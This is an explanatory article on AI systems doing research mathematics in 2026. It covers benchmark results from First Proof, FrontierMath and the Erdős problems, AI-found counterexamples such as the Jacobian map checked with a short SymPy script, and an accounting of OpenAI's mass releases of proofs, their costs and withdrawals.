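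In October 2026 a third batch allowed human proofs of up to twelve pages and penalised wrong answers. Referees scored correctness from −1 to 1, and an average of at least 0.5 counted as a solution. *From Solvers to Research* gives the totals:

- ProofCouncil solved 9 of the 10 problems.
- GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's model without a harness, solved 7.
- MerLean, a harness from another outside team, solved 4.
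- Siege, Anthropic's harness for Claude Opus 5.5, solved 3.
- Humanize, built on the open-weight model Kimi K3, solved none.

*Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) reports that Siege submitted nothing on five problems and scored zero on each. Its score of 3 out of 10 therefore includes three correct answers out of the five it submitted. Building a system around a model did not always improve results. First Proof's *Third Batch* (2026) lists GPT-6 Astra as one of MerLean's two base models, yet MerLean solved three fewer problems than GPT-6 Astra did by itself.

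First Proof (2026) reports that every problem received a correct answer from at least one system, and that GPT-6 Astra's whole run cost $36 while ProofCouncil's cost $1,888. Referees considered the citations adequate in only four of GPT-6 Astra's ten answers. Humanize used about $2,000 of computing, and all its answers contained major errors.

OpenAI's models scored five in June and seven in October, but the difference is not a reliable measure of progress because both the problems and the scoring changed. First Proof credits both OpenAI's model and ProofCouncil with two more correct answers in October than in June, though ProofCouncil's gain is two only if its June score includes the problem it lost to server errors. *From Solvers to Research* advises against pooling the two batches. Comparing systems within the same batch is safer.

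### FrontierMath and answers that a computer can check

The second and third First Proof batches each needed about thirty experts to grade the answers. Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress, avoids this by using problems whose answers a computer can check. Its FrontierMath benchmark began with four tiers of questions with known answers. Tier 4, the hardest, can no longer distinguish between the best models. QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (September 2026) that GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on a revised version. The best score was about 5% when Epoch launched the tier in July 2025.

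FrontierMath: Open Problems is a separate collection of about 50 questions that were unsolved when Epoch AI added them. Each has a program, called a verifier, that checks proposed answers. One example in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* resembles the puzzle about dinner guests. It concerns "books", which are sets of trios that all share the same two people, as the pages of a book share a spine. The task is to design a party of a given size in which acquaintances never form a book of one size and strangers never form a book of the next size. Such a party may be very hard to find, but a computer can check a proposed one by going through the guests.

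Epoch AI sorts the problems by how significant a solution would be, as well as by how hard they look. According to its *About FrontierMath*, this ranking relies on the opinions of mathematicians, especially those on the benchmark's editorial board. Epoch classes the problem about books as "moderately interesting".

The first problem that AI solved was in the same category. Will Brian and Paul Larson had conjectured the result in a 2019 paper but could not prove it then or in several later attempts. Kevin Barreto and Liam Price obtained the solution from GPT-5.4 Pro. Epoch AI's *First AI solution on FrontierMath* reports that Brian had expected a solution to be publishable in a standard specialist journal and fairly likely to raise new questions. He now plans to write up the solution.

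Epoch then gave three other models four tries each. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded once, and Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 succeeded twice, according to Epoch AI's *A Ramsey-style Problem on Hypergraphs*. Several models could therefore solve the problem, but one try with each could easily have produced no solution.

A total score on this collection would be hard to interpret. Adamczewski and Bloom report Epoch's estimate that 10% to 40% of the problems have no solution of the required form, so even a perfect system would fail on them. In July 2026 Epoch removed two problems because their verifiers could not detect correct solutions reliably enough. Most open problems cannot be included because they ask for a proof that something holds in every case, which leaves no single object to check.

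Epoch AI's financial ties to OpenAI raise a question of independence. Epoch discloses that OpenAI funded the original four tiers and is the only organisation to have bought access to the verifiers for the open problems. Epoch developed the open-problem collection independently and owns it.

### The Erdős problems

Hundreds of questions by Paul Erdős were already on a public list when AI systems became able to do research mathematics, so they are a natural experiment. Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician who died in 1996, published more than 1,500 papers and asked questions constantly. He often offered prizes for answers, which Quanta Magazine says ranged from a token $10 or $25 to thousands of dollars for problems he considered important or difficult.

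Thomas Bloom, of the University of Manchester, started his online list of Erdős problems in 2023. *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025) reports that the list had 1,105 problems on October 31, 2025, of which 685 were marked open. "Open" means roughly that at least one professional mathematician has searched the internet for a published solution and not found one. A failed search is much weaker evidence that a problem is difficult than a failed attempt at a proof.

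That month, Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's vice president of science, announced that GPT-5 had solved ten previously unsolved Erdős problems. The model had actually found the solutions in existing papers that Bloom had not known about. Bloom called the claim "a dramatic misrepresentation", and Weil deleted his post (SiliconANGLE, 2026). The finds corrected ten entries in the list and could save people from working on solved problems, but they were not evidence that GPT-5 could prove anything new.

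The episode brought much more attention to the site, and Tao set up a community wiki to track what people achieved there with AI. In January 2026, *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* described the first recognised case of an AI system autonomously solving one of the problems for which nobody could find an earlier solution. Barreto, who helped produce the result, stresses that the argument closely follows earlier human work.

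#### What was left of 700 attempts

The fullest accounting of failures concerns Aletheia's run on 700 of these problems in December 2025. Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026), in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, took Tao's advice and gave prominence to the wrong answers as well as the right ones. Only 13 of the 200 graded answers were correct answers to the question Erdős had meant to ask, and Feng and colleagues divided those 13 as follows:

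- Two were new solutions to a whole problem.
- Two were new solutions to part of a problem.
- Four were solutions that Aletheia had apparently worked out for itself, but that were already in the literature.
- Five were solutions that it had found in existing papers.

That leaves four new results, or 2% of the graded answers. The team had once counted nine, but the number kept falling as its members and outside experts found older solutions, and it fell again after the paper was public. Checking the literature and the intended meaning took longer than checking the proofs. The team's experts thought that none of the four deserved its own research paper, and that some were at the level of student exercises for anyone who knew the existing results.

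Dividing 13 by 700 gives 1.9%, but this is not a solve rate for open problems. Nine of the 13 problems already had published solutions. Others among the 700 were ambiguous or misstated, sometimes because Erdős had written them down wrongly. The team also read only the answers that Aletheia's own verifier had approved, so it would have missed any correct proof the verifier rejected. Counting only the four new results gives about 0.6%, but the 700 still include the flawed problems, and the team could still have missed correct proofs.

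A problem can stay open even if its solution is easy. An offhand remark in a 1981 paper answers problem 1089, and the people who wrote it seem not to have known that Erdős had asked the question. Problem 397 turned out to be a variant of a question from China's 2012 olympiad team selection test. Feng and colleagues concluded that the problems Aletheia resolved had stayed open because they were obscure rather than difficult. They find it plausible that people had already found even the apparently new solutions, perhaps as special cases of general theorems, and had not thought them worth publishing.

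By early February 2026, AI systems had fully solved eight Erdős problems with new arguments of their own and partly solved two more, according to a count by Feng and colleagues. Many more attempts followed, including DeepMind's run on 353 formal statements. The number of problems marked open fell from 700 in December 2025 to 652 in August 2026. This drop of 48 doesn't measure how many problems AI solved, because mathematicians solve some themselves, literature searches settle others, and the list keeps growing.

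### Open problems and hard problems

Bloom used to object when people measured AI progress by his list, because the problems differ so much in difficulty, importance and the effort that anyone had put into them. Many of those that AI systems solved had been forgotten until his website made them popular, and they needed only straightforward changes to well-known techniques. But he and Adamczewski single out problems 90, 146 and 183 as famous questions with many papers and partial results behind them. They describe the AI solutions of these three as a watershed. (Problem 90 is the unit-distance conjecture, which an OpenAI model disproved in May 2026.)

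Published partial results and reports of failed attempts by specialists are good evidence that a problem has resisted effort. Brian's conjecture had some such evidence, since two specialists had tried repeatedly to settle it, but the unit-distance conjecture had far more. When a problem has no such history, nobody knows whether it is easy or extremely hard. Even a long history does not guarantee that the solution will be deep. Adamczewski and Bloom accept that a famous problem may be solved by a small change to existing methods that everyone had missed.

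They tried to identify the hard problems in advance with their benchmark, FrontierMath Erdős. Bloom chose conjectures whose solution would merit a paper in a high-level journal if a person found it, and most had received decades of attention. With one attempt at each problem, GPT-6 Astra had the best score, solving 2 out of 68. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none.

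GPT-6 Astra has a solve rate of about 98% on FrontierMath's Tier 4 and 70% on First Proof's third batch, while a pre-release version had a solve rate of 3% on Bloom's selection of Erdős problems. Much of the difference presumably comes from the problems. The first two sets contain only questions that people had already answered, and First Proof limits the length of the human proof. The Erdős benchmark also requires a proof in Lean, which adds to the work.

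The score also depends on the budget. In the same run, GPT-6 Astra disproved the conjecture in Erdős problem 1, but Adamczewski and Bloom left the result out of the score because it cost $405, more than the $300 limit. The problem dates from 1931 and was probably the oldest of Erdős's that was still open. It concerns sets of whole numbers in which no two selections add up to the same total. The set {1, 2, 4, 8} has this property, and so does {3, 5, 6, 7}, whose largest number is smaller. Erdős conjectured that the largest number in such a set of *n* numbers is always at least some fixed fraction of $2^n$. GPT-6 Astra proved that no fixed fraction, however small, works for every *n*.

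The average success rate was 3%, but repeated attempts show that the chance of success varied between conjectures. GPT-6 Astra disproved problem 74 in all six attempts and proved problem 126 in all four. Of the 63 conjectures it never solved, 56 had between two and five completed attempts each, 172 in total. If each attempt had a 3% chance of success, about five of those 172 would be expected to succeed, but none did.

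## What does a counterexample found by AI look like?

Some of the Erdős conjectures that GPT-6 Astra settled were false, and machines are well suited to refuting false conjectures. Proving a general claim means covering every case, usually infinitely many, but refuting it takes only one counterexample. It doesn't matter whether the counterexample came from a lucky guess or a deep theory, as long as it passes the check.

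Counterexamples found by AI vary greatly in how much checking they need. Anyone with a laptop can confirm the 2026 counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in a few minutes. Specialists had to read a proof to confirm OpenAI's disproof of the unit-distance conjecture, and the Lean files for the exotic four-dimensional spheres of December 2026 run to hundreds of thousands of lines.

### The Jacobian conjecture

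A *polynomial map* turns one list of numbers into another by adding and multiplying. For example, the map that sends (*x*, *y*) to (*x* + *y*², *y*) is easy to reverse, because the second output is *y*, and subtracting its square from the first output gives back *x*. A map cannot be reversed if it sends two different points to the same place, as squaring does with 3 and −3.

The *Jacobian determinant*, calculated from a map's derivatives, measures how much the map stretches or shrinks volume near each point. If it is not zero at a point, the map is reversible in some small region around that point. For the map that squares *x*, it is the derivative 2*x*, which is zero at 0, where the graph turns around. For the map that sends (*x*, *y*) to (*x* + *y*², *y*), it is 1 everywhere.

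The Jacobian conjecture, which dates from 1939, is about polynomial maps whose Jacobian determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere. Such a map can be reversed near every point, and the conjecture is that another polynomial map reverses it everywhere. With one variable this is obvious, because a graph with constant non-zero slope is a straight line.

There was evidence both for and against the Jacobian conjecture. *Counterexamples to the Jacobian conjecture in dimensions greater than two* (2026) recalls that Wang had proved it for maps of degree at most 2, in any number of variables. But Pinchuk had found a polynomial map of the real plane that sends different points to the same point, although its Jacobian determinant is never zero. The conjecture requires a constant determinant, and this one varies, so the map did not refute it. Computer calculations had confirmed the two-variable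 case up to degree 100, according to Monash Lens' *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’*, which takes its title from the social media post that refuted the conjecture in three variables.

Levent Alpöge announced the counterexample on July 20, 2026. He credited Akhil Mathew with prompting the question and Anthropic's model Claude Fable with work leading to the map, as Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026), in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, report. If *w* stands for 1 + *xy*, the map sends (*x*, *y*, *z*) to these three numbers:

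$$
\begin{aligned}
f_1 &= w^3 z + y^2 w\,(3w+1)\\
f_2 &= y + 3x\left(w^2 z + y^2(3w+1)\right)\\
f_3 &= x\left(2 - 3xy - x^2 z\right)
\end{aligned}
$$

The first thing to check is that two points have the same image. At (0, 0, −1/4) nearly every term vanishes, and the result is (−1/4, 0, 0). At (1, −3/2, 13/2) the product *xy* is −3/2, so *w* and 3*w* + 1 both equal −1/2. This gives:

$$
\begin{aligned}
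f_1 &= -\tfrac{1}{8}\cdot\tfrac{13}{2} + \tfrac{9}{4}\cdot\tfrac{1}{4} = -\tfrac{13}{16}+\tfrac{9}{16} = -\tfrac14\\
f_2 &= -\tfrac32 + \tfrac{39}{8} - \tfrac{27}{8} = 0\\
f_3 &= 2 + \tfrac92 - \tfrac{13}{2} = 0
\end{aligned}
$$

The point (−1, 3/2, 13/2) also lands there. The second thing to check is the determinant, which is tedious by hand but takes a few lines in SymPy, a free algebra library for the Python language:

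```
from sympy import symbols, Matrix, expand
x, y, z = symbols("x y z")
w = 1 + x*y
F = Matrix([w**3*z + y**2*w*(3*w + 1),
            y + 3*x*(w**2*z + y**2*(3*w + 1)),
            x*(2 - 3*x*y - x**2*z)])
print(expand(F.jacobian([x, y, z]).det()))
```

The program prints `-2`. Every term containing *x*, *y* or *z* has cancelled, so the determinant is constant and the conjecture is false. Ramos and his co-authors' check in the proof assistant Isabelle is dated the same day as the announcement. Adding variables that the map leaves unchanged extends the counterexample to every dimension above three, as *On the Density of Polynomial Mappings Satisfying the Jacobian Conjecture* (2026) explains. The two-variable case is still open.

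#### Where the map comes from

A blind search would almost certainly have missed this map. *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (Tao, 2026) points out that the Jacobian determinant of a degree-7 map in three variables could have degree 18. For the determinant to be constant, all 1,329 of its non-constant coefficients must be zero. The map's three polynomials have only 360 coefficients to adjust, 120 each.

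Tao published an explanation the day after the announcement, building on a geometric account that was already online. It starts from the fact that multiplying a linear expression by a quadratic one gives a cubic. Going backwards is ambiguous, because a cubic with three different linear factors leaves three choices of which one to split off. For example:

$$s^2t - \tfrac14 t^3 = t\,\left(s-\tfrac12 t\right)\left(s+\tfrac12 t\right)$$

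Alpöge's map is this multiplication written in the coordinates *x*, *y*, *z*. Each point (*x*, *y*, *z*) represents a linear expression and a quadratic one, and the linear one is *xs* + (1 + *xy*)*t*. The outputs are the coefficients of their cubic product, up to factors of 2, with one coefficient fixed at 1. The linear factor is *t* at (0, 0, −1/4) and *s* − *t*/2 at (1, −3/2, 13/2). At the third point, it is the remaining factor of the cubic above, with its sign reversed. All three pairs multiply to that cubic, so the three points have the same image.

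This also explains why the map is reversible near every point. A small change in the cubic moves its factors only slightly, so anyone who knows roughly which factor was split off can still identify it. That would fail if the linear expression were also a factor of the quadratic. Tao's construction prevents this with a condition that forces the coefficients to grow without limit as two factors approach each other, so points that might have collided go to infinity instead.

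The pairs that satisfy this condition form a curved three-dimensional set inside a five-dimensional space. The remaining coincidence is that a polynomial change of variables turns this set into ordinary three-dimensional space. Tao confirmed this by calculation but wrote that he had no completely satisfactory geometric explanation for it.

### The unit-distance conjecture

In 1946, Erdős asked how many pairs of points can be exactly distance 1 apart among *n* points in the plane. Call the largest possible number *u*(*n*). Three points can form an equilateral triangle with sides of length 1, so *u*(3) = 3. Two such triangles that share a side give four points with five pairs at distance 1.

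For large *n*, a row of points spaced 1 apart gives *n* − 1 pairs at distance 1. A square grid with the same spacing gives about 2*n*, since most points have four neighbours and each pair involves two points. A finer grid gives more pairs. If the spacing is 1/5, the point three steps across and four steps up is at distance exactly 1, because 3² + 4² = 5². Most points then have 12 partners, for a total of about 6*n* pairs. A spacing of 1/65 gives 36 partners and about 18*n* pairs, provided the grid is large enough that few points are near its edges.

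By choosing the spacing well, Erdős got

$$u(n) \ge n^{1 + C/\log\log n}$$

for some constant *C*. The extra term in the exponent shrinks to zero as *n* grows, so this beats any fixed multiple of *n* but eventually falls behind even *n* to the power 1.001. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could do essentially better. In 1984 Spencer, Szemerédi and Trotter proved that *u*(*n*) is at most a constant times $n^{4/3}$. Mathematicians wrote many papers on the problem but hardly improved either bound, according to the blog Computational Complexity (2026).

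On May 20, 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that an internal general-purpose model had disproved the conjecture, during a test on a collection of Erdős problems. For some fixed δ > 0 and infinitely many values of *n*, the model proved that

$$u(n) \ge n^{1+\delta}$$

The original proof gave no value for δ, but Will Sawin, a mathematician at Princeton, then showed that 0.014 works. The Decoder reports that he puts the gain at about 1% for each doubling of the number of points. With a gain this small, nobody could have found the answer by drawing examples. The plain grid already gives 2*n* pairs, and the factor $n^{0.014}$ does not reach 2 until *n* is about 3 × 10²¹.

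The idea came from viewing Erdős's own grid in the complex plane, where its points are the *Gaussian integers*, numbers *a* + *bi* with *a* and *b* whole. The prime 5 factors among them as (2 + *i*)(2 − *i*), and dividing one factor by the other gives (3 + 4*i*)/5, the step of length 1 in the example above. More primes that factor this way give more steps of length 1, but they also require a finer grid.

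OpenAI's model replaced the Gaussian integers with more complicated number systems that have richer symmetries and so produce many more steps of length 1. The hard part was showing that suitable systems exist. The model did this using infinite class field towers, which are endless chains of number systems, each built on the one before, and Golod–Shafarevich theory, which can show that such a chain never ends. Number theorists already knew these tools but were surprised that they had a connection to distances in the plane.

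Outside mathematicians checked the proof and wrote a companion paper explaining it. Ars Technica's *An OpenAI model solved a famous math problem* (2026) reports that the mathematician Daniel Litt described this as the first autonomous AI result he found exciting in itself. Another mathematician, Wood, told Scientific American (*OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet*) that very similar ideas were already in the literature and that the model had not credited them.

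According to an article from the Mathematical Association of America (MAA), the model succeeded where mathematicians had not because it started from the assumption that Erdős was wrong and kept trying known approaches until one worked. This is plausible, since most of the evidence had suggested that he was right. Mathematicians had even proved that the conjecture holds, in some sense, for most other ways of measuring distance. A specialist who expected Erdős to be right had little reason to spend months trying to disprove the conjecture.

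### Exotic four-dimensional spheres

The points at distance 1 from a centre form a circle in the plane, an ordinary sphere in three-dimensional space, and the standard four-dimensional sphere in five-dimensional space. Topologists regard two spaces as the same if a continuous map matches their points one to one and the reverse map is continuous too. A smooth match also requires both maps to have derivatives of every order.

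GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) illustrates the difference with *y* = *x*³. This function matches the number line with itself, and both it and its inverse, the cube root, are continuous. But the cube root has no derivative at 0, where its tangent is vertical. The two lines are still smoothly the same, because *y* = *x* matches them smoothly in both directions. To show that two spaces are smoothly different, one has to prove that no map between them does this.

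In 1982 Michael Freedman proved that any four-dimensional space with the same basic shape as the standard sphere can be matched to it continuously. The *smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture* was that a smooth match always exists too. A counterexample is called an exotic sphere. Mathematicians had long proposed candidates, but the main difficulty was proving that one differed from the standard sphere. Some of the best-known candidates turned out to be the standard sphere in an unfamiliar form.

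An internal OpenAI model disproved the conjecture in six papers dated December 4, 2026. The model used *invariants*, quantities that must agree for any two spaces that match smoothly, to rule out every smooth map at once. The 177-page lead paper builds its spheres from pairs of knots (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Says Its AI Disproved the Smooth 4D Poincaré Conjecture*). Its invariant is the skein lasagna module, an algebraic object that records surfaces inside a space. The module is one-dimensional for the standard sphere and infinite-dimensional for the new ones.

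A separate argument uses monopoles, which are solutions of certain equations from physics. One of the papers calculates that an exotic sphere's Yamabe invariant, which roughly measures how positively curved a space can be, is −8√2π (about −35.5), whereas the standard sphere's is positive. Lean has checked a monopole proof that an exotic sphere exists, but not the papers' further result that there are infinitely many. Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of the claimed smooth 4D Poincaré disproof* (2026) counted about 328,000 lines in the Lean files it examined.

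Kim Morrison, who defined the lasagna modules with Kevin Walker and Paul Wedrich, was delighted that one of the two proofs followed a programme they had helped develop. In *The smooth 4d Poincaré conjecture is apparently false!*, Morrison (2026) published a plan for formalising that proof, which was not in Lean, and invited readers to use their own AI systems to work on the missing parts.

### Is a counterexample a lesser contribution?

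A counterexample that shows a claim is false without explaining why is arguably worth less than a proof. Alpöge's map came with no such explanation on the day he announced it. Tao wrote that in its published form the construction looked like "a massive miracle". Arno van den Essen, who had worked on the conjecture since 1985, was pleasantly surprised by the map but could not see how anyone had found it. In *An elementary way to find a counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (2026), he set out to show how someone could have found a counterexample without AI, using only elementary mathematics.

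People supplied most of that explanation afterwards, though Tao used a chatbot to discuss the problem and confirm some of his calculations. The counterexample gave them something definite to explain, which decades of work on a false statement had not. The short check also helped, because it let van den Essen and Tao start from a map they knew was correct.

How much a result explains depends more on the argument behind it than on whether it proves or refutes a conjecture. A proof does not always explain more than a counterexample, as the dispute over the four-colour theorem showed. The exotic spheres are counterexamples, but the argument for them includes a new theory of how lasagna modules behave when one glues spaces together.

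A counterexample can also be used to build others. *A five-variable counterexample to the Hessian conjecture* (2026), which appeared the same month as Alpöge's map, uses the map to refute a related conjecture about the derivatives of a single polynomial. The new counterexample is a polynomial of degree 14 that readers can again check by hand.

The map ended the search for a general proof in three or more variables, but it also made older results more informative. Wang's theorem shows that the conjecture holds up to degree 2, and Alpöge's map has degree 7, so in three variables the conjecture must first fail at some degree from 3 to 7. Mathematicians can now ask which degree it is, a question that did not arise while the conjecture seemed true.

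The unit-distance result is a harder case. The disproof ruled out the precise answer Erdős had conjectured without supplying another, so the best possible exponent could be anywhere between 1.014 and 4/3. Thomas Bloom asked in the companion paper whether mathematicians now understand discrete geometry better, and answered "a moderated yes". He thinks the proof showed that number theory has far more to offer on such questions than people had suspected, and he expects number theorists to look closely at other open problems in discrete geometry. If they solve some of those problems with the same tools, the construction will be a more significant contribution than the answer to Erdős's question.

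## What did the mass releases of 2026 contain, and what did they cost?

When OpenAI disproved the unit-distance conjecture in May 2026, outside mathematicians had one proof to read. In August the company published ten results at once, and in October it published 722 manuscripts.

### Ten results in August

The ten results came from an internal version of Astra, which OpenAI later released as GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI published them on August 1, each with a manuscript, an account of the model's reasoning and a Lean proof, according to Arkolith's *OpenAI Astra Puts AI Math Claims on a Proof Clock*.

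One result extends the puzzle about six dinner guests to more kinds of relationship. With three kinds instead of two, you need 17 guests to guarantee three who all have the same relationship with one another. Astra proved that the number of guests needed grows faster than exponentially as the number of kinds increases, which settled Erdős problem 183.

Another result is an upper bound on how densely equal spheres can fill high-dimensional space. AlphaEvolve's searches cannot produce this kind of bound.

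Astra also proved that non-sofic groups exist. A *group* is a collection of reversible operations that can be combined, such as the turns of a Rubik's cube. Shuffles of a finite set can imitate many infinite groups. For example, adding 1 to a whole number is like moving the hand of a clock forward an hour, and the more hours the clock has, the better the imitation. A group is *sofic* if shuffles can imitate it as closely as anyone likes. Nobody had known whether every group was sofic.

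The other seven results were:

- much tighter limits on the size of error-correcting codes
- a disproof of Connes's rigidity conjecture, which said that an algebraic object built from a group determines the group in certain cases
- a lower bound on the arithmetic needed to compute the permanent, a relative of the determinant
- a proof that two players who share quantum entanglement but cannot talk have an exponentially shrinking chance of winning every copy of a game played many times at once (unless they can always win a single copy)
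- a proof that even roughly locating the nearest point of a high-dimensional grid is hard, a question related to cryptography
- the largest possible volume of a convex shape whose centre of mass is the only grid point inside it
- answers to Erdős problems 146 and 180, on how many links a network can have without containing certain patterns

thezvi, in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, quotes OpenAI's estimate that finding all ten solutions took about $2,000 of computing, at the prices of its public model Sol. That is $200 per result, but it leaves out the unsuccessful attempts and the cost of developing the model. Noam Brown of OpenAI said the company had tried other major problems without success. He did not say how many, so nobody can calculate a solve rate from his account.

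#### Could public models have found them?

Levent Alpöge, who had announced the Jacobian counterexample, gave the ten problems to Claude Fable. It solved five within a day, working from a generic prompt and without internet access. Sol and Fable each proved a sixth result, that non-sofic groups exist, in ordinary chat sessions, so public models reproduced at least six of the ten. Alpöge thought Fable and Astra had used essentially the same argument on only one of the five from his test, the volume problem, which makes it less likely that Fable had seen OpenAI's proofs.

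The mathematician Elliot Glazer took this as evidence that Astra was not much better than Sol and that OpenAI had mostly put more effort into finding solvable problems. But Alpöge had the advantage of starting with ten problems that a model had just solved, while OpenAI had to find them among others on which Astra failed. For a fair comparison, Sol would have had to attempt every problem Astra tried, with the same budget.

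Henry Yuen, who proved a weaker version of the theorem about quantum games in 2016, had tried GPT-5.5 on the problem a month earlier and got little from it. He presumed Astra's proof was correct because there was a Lean version, and he could see that it began where his own paper stopped. He thought he might be able to check the calculations in an afternoon, but he would still not know why anyone would have tried this approach.

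### 722 manuscripts in October

OpenAI began training another internal model on August 28. OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*, a statement of September 21, announced that this model had resolved the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow that carries a million-dollar prize, and more than 100 other long-standing problems. The company published the details of a larger set on October 6. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) counts 722 manuscripts on 372 problems.

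Manuscripts outnumber problems because OpenAI grouped related papers into families. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), which lists part of the release by field, has 40 families in theoretical computer science, containing 73 papers. One combinatorics paper is about the minimum number of colours needed to colour every point of the plane so that no two points at distance 1 have the same colour. Seven colours were already known to suffice, and the model proved that five do not, so the minimum is six or seven.

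Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, report that OpenAI classed 63% of the 372 problems as fully solved and a further 27% as solved in special cases. Only 78 of the results, or 21%, are counterexamples. The Express Tribune's *OpenAI releases findings on hundreds of math problems* (2026) gives the number of problems OpenAI tried as about 4,000, which makes it possible to work out solve rates:

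| Outcome | Problems | Share of the 372 | Share of all problems tried |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully solved | about 234 | 63% | 5.9% |
| Special cases solved | about 100 | 27% | 2.5% |
| Neither | about 37 | 10% | 0.9% |
| All problems in the release | 372 | 100% | 9.3% |

The solve rate is therefore about 6% if only full solutions count, and 9.3% if every problem in the release does. Leech and colleagues point out that OpenAI had earlier announced a rate of 45%. The most likely explanation for the difference is that the earlier figure came from a much shorter list. If it refers to the "more than 100" problems announced in September, the model had tried only a few hundred by then. For example, 100 solutions at a rate of 45% would mean about 220 problems. The other 272 solutions would then have come from about 3,780 problems, a rate of 7%. It is much easier for a laboratory to find 220 problems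 that suit its model than 4,000. The two figures may also differ in how they count partial solutions.

#### The price of a result

OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* says that the average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate that this cost between $100 and $1,000. Dent (2026) reports in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that, according to OpenAI, most results came from a single prompt to a single agent.

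These figures cover only the successful attempts. If each failed attempt cost as much as a successful one, OpenAI spent between $400,000 and $4 million on about 4,000 problems. That is roughly $1,000 to $11,000 for each problem in the release, about eleven times the cost of the successful attempt alone. Failed attempts may well have cost more than successful ones, since a model can stop early once it finds a proof.

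#### Withdrawals and repairs

On October 7 OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error. Retraction Watch reports that the error invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two used. By October 10 OpenAI had repaired 14 others. Leech and colleagues consider such repairs normal for new mathematics.

At least 17 of the 722 manuscripts (2.4%) were faulty. The true number may be higher, because nobody could have read more than a small part of the release in four days. According to Signal Desk's *‘Pure insanity’* (2026), a summary of a report in The Verge, OpenAI had formalised the main results of 300 of the remaining 719 manuscripts in Lean. The company warned in its notes that some of the others could have problems.

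### A strip with no zeros

One of the release's most celebrated results concerns the *zeta function*, which links the whole numbers to the primes:

$$\zeta(s) = 1 + \frac{1}{2^s} + \frac{1}{3^s} + \cdots = \prod_{p\ \text{prime}} \frac{1}{1-p^{-s}}$$

Here *s* is a complex number, and the formula works when the real part of *s* is greater than 1. Mathematicians extend the function to the rest of the complex plane, where it equals zero at infinitely many points. Some of these zeros are easy to locate, and the others lie in a vertical strip where the real part is between 0 and 1. The positions of the zeros in the strip determine how regularly the primes are spaced. The Riemann hypothesis is that these zeros all lie on the strip's centre line, where the real part is 1/2.

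In a 199-page paper, OpenAI's model proved that none of the zeros has a real part above 7/8. The zeros are symmetric about the centre line, so none has a real part below 1/8 either, and a quarter of the strip contains no zeros. Before this, mathematicians could exclude only a sliver along each edge that narrows further up the strip.

This result limits how far the number of primes below *x* can stray from the standard estimate. The error is at most about $x^{7/8}$, and the Riemann hypothesis would lower that limit to about $x^{1/2}$. For example, there are about $1.8 \times 10^{22}$ primes below $10^{24}$. Ignoring smaller factors, the new limit on the error there is $10^{21}$, and the Riemann hypothesis would lower it to $10^{12}$.

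The proof does not appear to depend on unchecked papers elsewhere in the release. Lean has verified it, and someone outside OpenAI has repeated the check. The formal statement is nine lines long and uses Mathlib's definition of the zeta function, so Leech and colleagues see little room for a misleading translation into Lean. Human experts have also worked through the argument, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026). OpenAI did not find the proof with its standard procedure, and Leech and colleagues infer that it took far more than three hours of computing.

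The November proof of the Riemann hypothesis gives a stronger result for the zeta function than the October paper. But the October paper also covers the Dirichlet *L*-functions, which the original Riemann hypothesis does not cover. These are related to the zeta function and are used to study primes in sequences such as 3, 7, 11, 15.

### Hilbert's tenth problem over the rationals

The equation *y*² = *x*³ − 2 has a solution in whole numbers, *x* = 3 and *y* = 5. It also has solutions in fractions, such as *x* = 129/100 and *y* = 383/1000. In 1900 David Hilbert asked for a procedure to decide whether any equation of this kind has a solution in whole numbers. A computer can try one possibility after another, but if there is no solution, it will search forever. Since 1970 mathematicians have known that no algorithm gives the right answer for every equation.

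The same question about fractions stayed open. One strategy was to find equations that have a solution in fractions exactly when a given fraction is a whole number. These would turn any question about whole-number solutions into one about fractions, so an algorithm for fractions would also answer the whole-number questions, which no algorithm can do. But nobody could find such equations. OpenAI's model proved in 62 pages that there is no algorithm for fractions either, using an argument that does not need these equations.

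This proof depends on two other papers in the release, one about elliptic curves and one about the Fontaine–Mazur conjecture in number theory. On October 10, Leech and colleagues described both as unconfirmed. If either is wrong, the proof has a gap even if all 62 of its pages are correct, though the theorem might still be true. The sign error of October 7 had already spread this way from one manuscript to two others.

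### The Unique Games Conjecture

Suppose Ann, Ben and Cal must each wear a red, green or blue hat, subject to three rules. Ben's colour must come straight after Ann's in the cycle red, green, blue, red. Cal's must come straight after Ben's. Ann's must match Cal's. If Ann wears red, Ben must wear green and Cal must wear blue, which breaks the last rule. Starting with green or blue fails too, so at most two of the rules can hold at once.

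This is a *unique game*, because once one person in a rule has a colour, only one colour is possible for the other. Choosing a colour for one person and following the consequences makes it easy to check whether all the rules can hold. But in 2002 Subhash Khot conjectured that, with enough colours, it is NP-hard to distinguish games in which 99% of the rules can hold from those in which at most 1% can, and that the same is true for percentages even closer to 100 and 0. *NP-hard* means that a fast method for this task would give a fast method for every problem whose solutions are quick to check.

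The model proved this by turning 3SAT, a standard NP-hard logic puzzle, into a unique game. For any small fractions ε and δ, a solvable puzzle becomes a game in which at least a fraction 1 − ε of the rules can hold at once, while an unsolvable one becomes a game in which at most a fraction δ can. Anyone who could quickly tell the two kinds of game apart could therefore quickly tell whether a 3SAT puzzle has a solution.

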